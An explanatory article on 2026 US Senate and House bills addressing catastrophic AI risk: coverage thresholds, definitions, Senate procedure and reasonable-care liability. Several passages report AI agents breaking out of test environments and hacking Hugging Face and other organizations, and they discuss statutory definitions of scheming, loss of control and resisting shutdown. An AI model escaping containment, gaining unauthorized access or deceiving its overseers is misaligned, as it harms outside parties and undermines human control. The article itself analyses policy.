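# Catastrophic-risk bills for advanced AI in the United States Senate: what they would cover and how they are negotiated

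## Frontier AI, the Senate and the bills in play

Catastrophic-risk bills are proposed laws that aim to keep the most advanced artificial intelligence from causing mass death, mass injury or very large damage. Several were before the United States Congress in the autumn of 2026. Majority Leader John Thune (Republican, South Dakota) and Senators Ted Cruz (Republican, Texas) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat, Minnesota) were also negotiating another bill in private. None of these bills had become law when voters elected a new Congress on November 3.

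The private draft drew the most attention because of who was writing it. Thune sets the schedule of the full Senate, Cruz chairs the committee that would handle the bill, and Klobuchar was the leading Democrat in the talks. People following the talks said no other bill stood a chance before 2027 (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). By then, AI companies and advocacy groups were already sending Senate staff comments on the text, but the public had not seen it. Most of what is known about it comes from aides, lobbyists and the senators' remarks to reporters.

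### Frontier models and the companies that train them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and draft a contract, whereas an older kind of AI system might only read X-rays. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators usually substitute the amount of computation used to train the model. California's 2025 frontier law, for example, sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A company can calculate how much computation its training used before anyone has tested what the model can do.

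A frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Some laws and bills put heavier duties on developers above a certain size, commonly measured by revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would apply to AI companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). Revenue is an imperfect test because a laboratory can spend billions on research before it sells anything. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, describes a second test in that bill, which counts spending on AI development regardless of how the company accounts for it. According to the post, that test would probably cover Safe Superintelligence, a start-up last reported to be worth $32 billion.

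Senators single out these models partly because the most capable systems seem likeliest to cause the worst harms. Gold reported that Cruz described the draft as a response to "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". The other reason is that few companies build such models, so a law confined to those companies can be demanding without reaching every hospital or shop that uses AI. The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who sponsors the FRONTIER Act, argued in a statement that tying coverage to large research spending lets smaller firms keep building products instead of dealing with federal paperwork.

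A broad mandate has already kept one bill from passing quickly. On September 16, Senator John Kennedy (Republican, Louisiana) asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers of advanced models to install a "kill switch". Senator Rand Paul (Republican, Kentucky) objected that the open-ended mandate might cover search engines and medical software, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He also argued that Congress should understand the technology better before it imposes broad requirements. A tight definition of a frontier developer would address much of the first objection but not the second.

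### The break-in and the warnings of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. The models were working as agents, carrying out chains of actions on computers without a person directing each step. OpenAI later acknowledged that the system had also got into four other publicly available services, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. The company called the incident "unprecedented", and a few days later Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat, California) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican, Texas) unveiled their kill-switch bill, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

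Other companies reported similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed three in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments that outside evaluators ran, and then gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. Meta acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company. MeriTalk notes that a mistake in the test set-up had given Meta's model internet access, so the episode is weaker evidence than OpenAI's that models can break out of containment. The two kinds of failure may matter about equally to a legislator, since in both a company's own testing led to a break-in at another organization.

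Alarm grew sharply in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced in a thread on X that he had resigned, in part because the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Gold's story and Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) both use that wording. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* puts it more loosely as "in a decade", which would move the date from about 2030 to 2036.

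On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging companies to develop AI capability more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him the same day. WLRN called the agreement among these direct competitors a rare meeting of minds. AI-related stocks fell around the world when markets opened on Monday, September 14, Reuters reported. That day President Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as a "hoax", and Thune told reporters that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming the country's position in the AI race.

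The Senate talks were under way before the warnings made them more urgent. Gold described the three-senator draft as already in the works on September 10, two days before Amodei's essay. Aides told Roll Call that the new bill builds on the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act, which Thune and Klobuchar introduced in November 2023 (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

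### How a bill gets through the Senate

A senator introduces a bill, which receives a number with the prefix "S." (House bills carry "H.R."). The Senate then refers it to the committee responsible for its subject. Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* for himself and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) on September 29, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the same day.

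Most bills do not get past committee. The committee's chair decides which of them get a markup, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill gained a third sponsor, Marsha Blackburn (Republican, Tennessee), in March 2026, but the bill tracker PolicyRisk lists no recorded vote on it. An AI bill can clear this stage when the chair wants it to. Cruz's committee unanimously approved the CHATBOT Act, a bill on children's use of chatbots that he wrote with Brian Schatz (Democrat, Hawaii), according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*.

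A bill can pass on the Senate floor by a fast route or a slow one. In the fast route, called unanimous consent, a senator asks the chamber to pass the bill at once, and a single objection defeats the request. Paul stopped Kennedy's bill this way. Cruz did the same on September 29 to a bill from Mark Warner (Democrat, Virginia), according to Warner's office, as cited in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). A bill remains pending after an objection, and its sponsor can ask again or try the slow route.

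The slow route requires cloture, a vote to end debate so that the Senate can vote on the bill itself. Cloture normally takes 60 of the 100 senators, more than either party holds, so a contested bill needs support from both. Sixteen senators must sign the motion, the vote on it comes two session days later, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. Opponents can force the Senate through this process twice, once before it takes up the bill and again before the final vote. A majority leader with only a few weeks left on the calendar will therefore hesitate to use one on a bill that may fail. Bills with wide support can still move forward. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a package on energy permitting and data centers, which then faced amendments and a final vote, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) recounts.

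A bill that passes the Senate goes to the House of Representatives, which must approve the same text. If the House changes anything, the two chambers have to settle the difference and vote again. The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. A possible veto was a concern in the 2026 talks from the start. Trump said on September 14 that the government already had adequate powers over technology companies, and Reuters took the remark as a hint that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI.

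All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress. The current Congress, the 119th, ends in early January 2027, and every bill that has not become law by then lapses. Thune and Klobuchar's 2023 bill lapsed this way after getting out of committee. The weeks between the November election and January are called the lame-duck session because members who lost their seats or are retiring still vote in it.

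### The Commerce Committee and CAISI

The Commerce Committee is involved at nearly every stage. The Senate sends it most technology bills, including the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, even though that bill would put its testing program in the Department of Energy. The committee also oversees the Commerce Department, which employs the federal government's own AI safety researchers.

Those researchers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration set up the center in 2023 as the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or knowledge useful for biological weapons, and develop testing methods that others can use. Developers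 take part by agreement, and CAISI has no regulatory power to demand a model or hold back its release.

The White House has kept to the same voluntary approach. Under Executive Order 14409, companies may hand over certain frontier models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before a planned release, as King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* explains. Much of the argument over the bills is about whether to make such arrangements mandatory. Klobuchar told Reuters that she wants developers to "work with government experts to verify and test models". In the Commerce Department, those experts would presumably come from CAISI.

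The sponsors disagree about which part of the government should do the work. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, while the AI Kill Switch Act relies on the Department of Homeland Security. Warner's Secure AI Act (S. 5061), introduced in July, would give the National Security Agency access to frontier models at least 21 days before their release. Representative Lori Trahan (Democrat, Massachusetts), who wrote the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, prefers Commerce because the public could see the work there. She said AI safety would be "buried" inside the national security agencies, according to Roll Call.

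Control of the committee is about to pass to the Democrats, who won majorities in both chambers. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, expects them to press for frontier safety legislation from January. The committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, chaired it from 2021 to 2025 and could do so again, as MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* noted before the election. As chair, she would decide which AI bills get a markup. In October she published her own framework, in which she asks for federal standards, continuous testing and independent audits.

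### The bills

The table below lists the three-senator draft and the five introduced bills that bear most closely on it.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Date | Number | Status | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-senator draft | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Under negotiation in 2026 | None | Not introduced; talks at a standstill on September 29 | Federal oversight of the gravest risks from AI models |
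| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | September 29, 2025 | S. 2938 | In the Senate Commerce Committee | An Energy Department program to test advanced AI |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act | Warner (D), Schatz (D), Kim (D) | September 2026 | Not given in press reports | Cruz blocked passage by unanimous consent on September 29, 2026 | Stronger federal regulation and oversight of AI |
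| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I); Casar (D) in the House | September 23, 2026 | Not given in press reports | Introduced in both chambers | A ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced AI development |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | July 23, 2026 | H.R. 9925 | In two House committees; 11 cosponsors by November 18 | Transparency, audits and incident reports for large frontier developers |
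| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | July 23, 2026 | H.R. 9917 | Introduced; more cosponsors joined through October 5 | A working means of shutting down powerful AI systems |

The latest firm news of the three-senator draft comes from Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz told them there was no bipartisan agreement yet and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session. The senators do not appear to have published a text since.

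Warner's Secure AI Act of July concerns access for the National Security Agency. The bill that Cruz blocked is a separate, later one, and Warner's partners on it are Schatz and Andy Kim of New Jersey, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill on September 3, which some reports treat as the date of introduction. According to the sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, they introduced it on the day they unveiled the full text. That was September 23, the date of the Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The story described the bill as unlikely to pass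 in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, according to the legislative history at LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), although Crowell & Moring date it to June. In June, he and Trahan released a discussion draft, a text for public comment with no number and no formal standing, titled *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. That draft covered subjects ranging from frontier models to workforce development and AI literacy, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes. The FRONTIER Act turns one part of it into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The most prominent House effort therefore narrowed between June and July from a broad AI proposal to a bill about frontier developers, the same focus that Thune,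 Cruz and Klobuchar had chosen.

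## Which harms, models and companies a bill would cover

A bill limited to frontier developers still has to define the harms it concerns and the models and companies its duties apply to. Illinois and the House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act closely followed California's wording for both definitions, while Hawley and Blumenthal wrote different ones. Only hints are available about the definitions in the three-senator draft.

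### What counts as a catastrophic risk

California enacted its frontier law, SB 53, in September 2025. Under the definition in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's handling of a frontier model will materially contribute to a disaster above a certain size. More than 50 people must die or suffer serious injury, or property damage must exceed $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

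- gives "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Because the definition concerns a risk, a developer can fall under it before anyone comes to harm. The statute does not define how likely a risk must be to count as "material". Deaths and serious injuries count together, so ten deaths and 41 serious injuries are enough. The model need not be the only cause of the disaster, as long as its contribution is material.

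The law does not cover information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, unless the other source is a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data). Without that exception, a developer could excuse a dangerous answer by pointing to a competitor's chatbot. The law also does not cover lawful federal government activity, or harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

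Legislators have also considered other casualty thresholds. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, which is not the bill the state enacted, set it at 100 or more. Both kept $1 billion in damage as the alternative threshold.

Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026 and became the third state with such a law, after California and New York. Its definitions and thresholds closely track theirs, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, sets the damage figure for a catastrophe at $1 billion, the same as California's. CBS News' *With new Democratic Congress incoming, Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal* incorrectly gives it as more than $1 million.

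The FRONTIER Act keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion but changes some of the wording, according to the bill text on Rep. Trahan's House website. It adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons. It also replaces "expert-level assistance" with assistance that is "not publicly available", so the test is whether an attacker could have found the help elsewhere, whatever its quality. The bill excludes lost equity value from property damage. A large listed company's shares can lose more than $1 billion in value within a day of a bad security report. California's definition counts intangible property and has no such exclusion, so one could argue that a fall in share prices qualifies.

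The Hawley-Blumenthal bill sets no minimum for deaths or damage. It defines an "adverse AI incident" by a list of events, including a loss-of-control scenario, a risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group will weaponize the system, a threat to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", which means deceiving the people who design or operate the system. The list also covers significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets, as well as attempts to cause any of the listed events. The definition of loss of control is broad enough to cover much faulty software, because a system meets it if it "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators".

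That breadth would burden companies less than it seems to, because their obligations under the bill do not depend on whether an adverse incident has happened or is likely. Any developer above the computing threshold would have to join the testing program, and the list determines what the Department of Energy collects data about. In California, the definition of catastrophic risk determines what large developers must assess and publish, so its exact limits matter more to them.

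### How far the three-senator draft might reach

In a post on X, Cruz described the draft's target as "biological or nuclear threats". Klobuchar told Reuters that she wanted oversight of "the greatest risks posed by AI models", and Thune's phrase, "more consequential threats", is no more exact. An aide gave Reuters a few examples of the risks on which the draft would override state law, including a bad actor using AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. Since these were only examples, Cruz's phrase may not describe every threat the draft covers either.

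Scott Wisor, policy director at the Secure AI Project, told CBS News that some risks come from people who use AI to do harm and others from systems that do not act as their developers intended. This distinction helps show how the two senators' phrases differ. Biological and nuclear threats are mostly risks of misuse. A bill limited to them would cover a terrorist who gets a model's help with a pathogen, but not a model that breaks into computers on its own or one that resists being shut down without having hurt anybody yet. Read literally, it would also omit chemical and radiological weapons, which California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act all include.

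Klobuchar's phrase could include cyberattacks and loss of control, but it doesn't commit the drafters to covering either. Maria Cantwell has weighed in on the draft and may chair the Commerce Committee from January. Her more specific framework, as Crowell & Moring describe it, would require developers to report loss of control over autonomous agents and dangerous cyber capabilities. She also lists failures of critical safeguards and unsafe recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable AI systems. If her list influences the next version of the draft, that version will probably cover risks well beyond biology and nuclear weapons. A longer list could also override more state law, since the reported draft would block states from enforcing their own rules on certain risks.

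### Superintelligence

Some bills also single out superintelligence, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as models that exceed human-level intelligence. A statute would need a more precise definition than a news story does, because a model can far exceed people at mathematics and still fail at tasks most people find easy.

Hawley and Blumenthal's definition covers a system that can operate autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks", and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. It also covers a system that someone could easily modify to have all three characteristics. The bill would not prohibit such systems. Its program would help Congress judge whether one is likely to arise and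 would develop options for preventing or managing it, including nationalization.

The definition matters much more in the Sanders-Casar bill because it determines what companies may not build. According to the sponsors' summary, quoted by WLRN, it covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" and systems capable enough to dominate humans, for instance by overthrowing the U.S. government. Crowell & Moring list other criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorization, and to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down.

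The ban might already apply to existing products if meeting any one of those criteria were enough. AP reports that today's frontier models write their own internal code, which presumably speeds up AI research, and OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems without permission. If a system had to meet all the criteria, the ban would cover far fewer systems, and a developer could contest each criterion separately.

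### Hard cases

The California and Illinois definitions are hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the company. No report of the break-in mentions mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The models did evade control, so the incident could be evidence of a foreseeable catastrophic risk, but it was not itself a catastrophe. SB 53 also covers "critical safety incidents", a category in which loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring can qualify without an injury, unless it does so in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

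OpenAI said the break-in happened during an internal evaluation that prompts models to attempt advanced hacking, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). The company could therefore argue that California's exception applies. A regulator could reply that the test was designed to elicit hacking inside a closed environment, not an escape from it. The regulator would still have to show that the models had deceived OpenAI and that the episode demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

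The FRONTIER Act avoids much of that argument because it defines a critical safety incident to include loss of control that causes no injury. The Hawley-Blumenthal list would also easily cover the break-in. The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not, even though the breach helped prompt that bill. It excludes incidents that occur during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) or other structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to third parties. The break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

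Suppose an attack shuts down a hospital network for a week and 12 patients die. The threshold of 50 includes serious injuries, so delayed surgery and missed treatment could bring the total above it. Damage is harder to count because the statutes cover property damage or loss, and a court would have to decide whether canceled operations and recovery costs qualify. Even if the harm is large enough, California and Illinois count a cyberattack only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so that clause would not cover a criminal gang that directed the model at each step. The FRONTIER Act could cover the gang through its reference to cyber weapons if the model gave help the gang could not have found publicly. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, a threat to the safety or reliability of critical infrastructure is enough, and a large hospital network could plausibly qualify.

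A bigger gap is harm that accumulates across many small incidents. A thousand separate frauds that cost $2 million each add up to $2 billion, twice the damage threshold, but each is far below it. The "single incident" requirement in California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act therefore excludes them, unless a court treats a coordinated campaign as one incident. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act leave room for that argument because they do not define "incident". Bamshad Mobasher, a professor at DePaul University, made a related criticism when he told CBS News that state laws such as the Illinois one concentrate on the bigger companies and not on downstream applications and the harm they may do. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill lists some gradual harms, such as damage to labor markets, but provides only for measuring their risk.

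A model can be dangerous even if only its developer uses it. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment", which includes internal use, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same words. The FRONTIER Act would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deployment would not apply to a purely internal model. Its duty to take part in testing would start earlier, because a company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to begin a training run.

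Reuters reported that the three senators were seeking a power to block the *release* of unsafe models. If the rest of their draft also depends on release, a company could run its most capable system internally for months without any duty under it. In a September 16 letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), advocacy groups had asked the Senate for more examination of models before companies deploy them "both internally and externally".

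### Counting the operations

California, Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill all set the threshold for models at more than 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. Utah's HB 286, a Republican-sponsored bill that died in the state senate in 2026, used the same figure, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

Engineers estimate the computation in a training run with a simple rule:

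training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text, often whole words or parts of words, that the model learns from. The factor of six comes from adding the operations per parameter for each token, which are about two when the model processes the token and about four more when the training procedure calculates how to adjust the parameter.

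A model with one trillion parameters (10<sup>12</sup>) and 20 trillion training tokens (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) therefore needs about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just above the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same text needs 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, about a quarter of the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, a model reaches the threshold at roughly 830 billion parameters.

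Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models the rule counts only the active parameters. If the trillion-parameter model activated 50 billion parameters for each token, its training would take about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, far below the line.

California, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act also count the operations used in later training, so a developer that trains a model in stages has to keep a running total. Later training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. If the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model used another 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.04 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the model would become a frontier model.

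### Revenue, spending and the size of the company

A company that crosses the computing threshold is a frontier developer. Most of the texts then apply a financial test to determine which of these developers have the heavier duties.

| Text | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and Illinois SB 315 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | For heavier duties, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year |
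| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | None |
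| AI Kill Switch Act | More than $100 million in training computation at U.S. cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |
| Three-senator draft | "Most advanced capabilities", according to Reuters | No reported test |

The $500 million revenue tests in the state laws and the Kill Switch Act count different revenue. California and Illinois count the gross revenue of the developer and its affiliates from any source, so a large conglomerate meets the test even if its AI model earns nothing. CBS News incorrectly describes the Illinois law as aimed at models that generate more than $500 million a year. The Kill Switch Act counts money earned from the system itself, so a company that offers a powerful model for free, perhaps to attract customers to another product, could fall outside that bill.

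The FRONTIER Act only partly covers laboratories that spend heavily but sell little, because a developer must pass both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large. Safe Superintelligence, which the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* predicted the bill would reach, would therefore enter the large tier only once it and its affiliates had taken in more than $50 million over three years. Below that figure, it could still be a frontier developer, with lighter duties, if it had trained a model above the computing threshold. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill avoids this gap by applying the same duties to a start-up as to Google.

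### Does computation measure danger?

The usual objection to the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is that computation is only a proxy for what a model can do, and that it becomes less accurate over time. As training methods improve, developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a dangerous model may eventually fall below the threshold. As hardware gets cheaper, more companies can also cross the threshold with models far behind the frontier. The California legislature acknowledged the first problem in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

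Distillation can produce a capable model whose counted computation is well below the threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model, and the student can pick up much of the teacher's ability with a fraction of the computation. The laws count the computation used to train the student but do not clearly add what was used to train the teacher.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and train the safeguards away, including people with no revenue and little hardware. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate floor amendment from May, the original developer is not responsible as developer for a version that an unaffiliated person has modified. That person becomes a frontier developer only if they meet the definition for the new version. But the computing power counted toward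 that definition includes the original training run. Read literally, this means a hobbyist who makes a small change to a very large model could become a frontier developer. On a narrower reading, the altered version would have no frontier developer.

Defenders of the threshold reasonably reply that a company can work out whether it is covered before training starts. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology, when it reviews the definitions, to give weight to that early certainty, to simplicity, and to whether outsiders can verify who is covered. When a model is distilled, the teacher model also remains covered if it is above the threshold, so its developer still has to assess the risks of offering it to the public. For open-weight models, the law can apply at release. Hawley and Blumenthal expressly treat an open-source release as deployment, and the FRONTIER Act lists the release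 of weights as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment.

Regular updates would answer part of the objection about cheaper training, but the texts differ in how far they allow them. California's department must recommend changes by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, and the legislature decides whether to adopt them. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the secretary of energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the under secretary could raise the computing and money thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would help if cheaper hardware pushed harmless models over the line, but Congress would have to amend the law if a better training method put a dangerous model below it.

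A bill could instead define covered models by what they can do. A capability test would catch an efficient or distilled model that a count of operations misses, and it could exempt a large model that turns out to be harmless. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, objects that there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, recursive self-improvement or even cyber and weapons capability. The framework would leave CAISI to develop the methods later, together with the companies whose models it measures. Until then, a developer might not know whether the law applied to it, and it would understand its model better than anyone else while having the most to lose from a high score.

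California combines the two approaches. Computation determines which models its law covers, and large developers must publish the capability thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A federal bill could do the same but have CAISI set the capability thresholds instead of the companies. Reuters' phrase for the models in the three-senator draft, those with the "most advanced capabilities", could also mean that models would be ranked against one another. An older model would then drop out of the law as newer ones overtook it, even though it could still give the same help to someone building a weapon.

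## A duty to take reasonable care

The main requirement in the three-senator draft was apparently a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. Reuters reported this on September 11, citing two Senate aides, one of whom added that companies would need to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". On September 14, Reuters reported, citing an aide and a lobbyist, that the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test their products.

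Reuters could not determine what would qualify as "reasonable". Its stories also leave open what penalty a company would face for inadequate proof, whether anyone except the secretary could enforce the duty, and whether victims could sue. It is also unclear whether the duty concerns a company's goals or its conduct. A company can design a product with the goal of preventing a catastrophe and still do it badly, whereas "reasonable steps" suggests a test of what the company actually did. The first version of Reuters' September 14 story used "evidence" where the later version used "proof", so neither word reliably indicates how much a company would have to show.

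### Reasonable care in negligence law

The phrase comes from negligence law, which lets people sue over harm caused by someone else's carelessness. In *Panel* (2026), an account of a Washington discussion about AI agents, Keith explained that the person suing generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and thereby caused an injury that the law recognizes. The standard is objective. A court asks what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done, so a sincere effort can still fall short.

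The AI AGENT Act, another Senate proposal, contains a traditional version of the standard. According to a summary from Senator Warner's office (2026), it would hold AI agents acting for a user to the care of an "ordinarily prudent person" in a similar position. That duty protects the user, whereas a duty to prevent catastrophes would mainly protect people who have no contract with the developer and may never have used its product.

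The Hugging Face break-in shows how a negligence claim might work. The panel discussed three questions about reasonable precautions: whether OpenAI had isolated its training environment well enough, watched its agents closely enough and acted quickly enough once it knew what they were doing. The parties could also dispute whether Hugging Face was injured. Soham Mehta of the Foundation for American Innovation told the panel that Hugging Face repelled the attack, but according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

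Courts can already hear claims of this kind. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both be used to hold AI companies accountable, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The three-senator draft would mainly add earlier oversight. The secretary could ask a developer about its precautions before anything had gone wrong, whereas a negligence suit normally requires an injury first.

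### Judge Hand's test

The best-known attempt to make "reasonable" precise came from Judge Learned Hand in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk with nobody aboard, and Hand had to decide whether its owner should have kept an attendant on it. He reasoned that the answer depended on the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident (P) and the size of the loss (L). The owner owed the precaution if

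B < P × L

Suppose a developer could spend $40 million on better isolation for models under test, and that this would prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. If the chance of the disaster is 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $1 trillion ÷ 10,000 = $100 million. The isolation system costs less than that, so reasonable care requires the developer to install it. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected loss is only $1 million, and the developer can reasonably do without the system. The expected loss equals the cost of the system when the chance is 1 in 25,000.

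This assumes that the system removes the whole risk. If it removes only part, its cost should be compared with the expected loss it prevents. At odds of 1 in 10,000, a system that halves the risk saves an expected $50 million and is still worth buying, but one that cuts the risk by a quarter saves an expected $25 million and is not.

Informed people disagree about P for AI by far more than a factor of 100. A barge owner could look up how often barges broke loose, but no AI model has yet caused a trillion-dollar disaster, so there is no frequency to look up. In 2025, AP reports, Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. Multiplying that by $1 trillion gives $250 billion, which would justify almost any precaution. But Amodei's estimate concerns AI as a whole, and a court would need the chance that one company's model causes one kind of harm,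 along with an estimate of how much one safeguard would reduce that chance.

A judge could average the experts' estimates. If the judge gives equal weight to 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, the expected loss is about $50 million and reasonable care requires the isolation system. If the higher estimate gets less than about 39 percent of the weight, the system isn't required. The outcome then depends on how far the judge believes each expert, so the formula is much less precise than it seems.

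The size of the loss is also disputable. Federal agencies commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a pandemic that killed ten million people would count as a loss of over $100 trillion. Even a 1-in-a-million risk of that loss would justify spending the $40 million.

According to Dickinson Wright, OpenAI says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about its agents' conduct. A frontier developer could therefore no longer plausibly call hacking by its agents unforeseeable. These smaller incidents can help estimate how often agents break into other systems, but not how often a break-in would lead to mass death.

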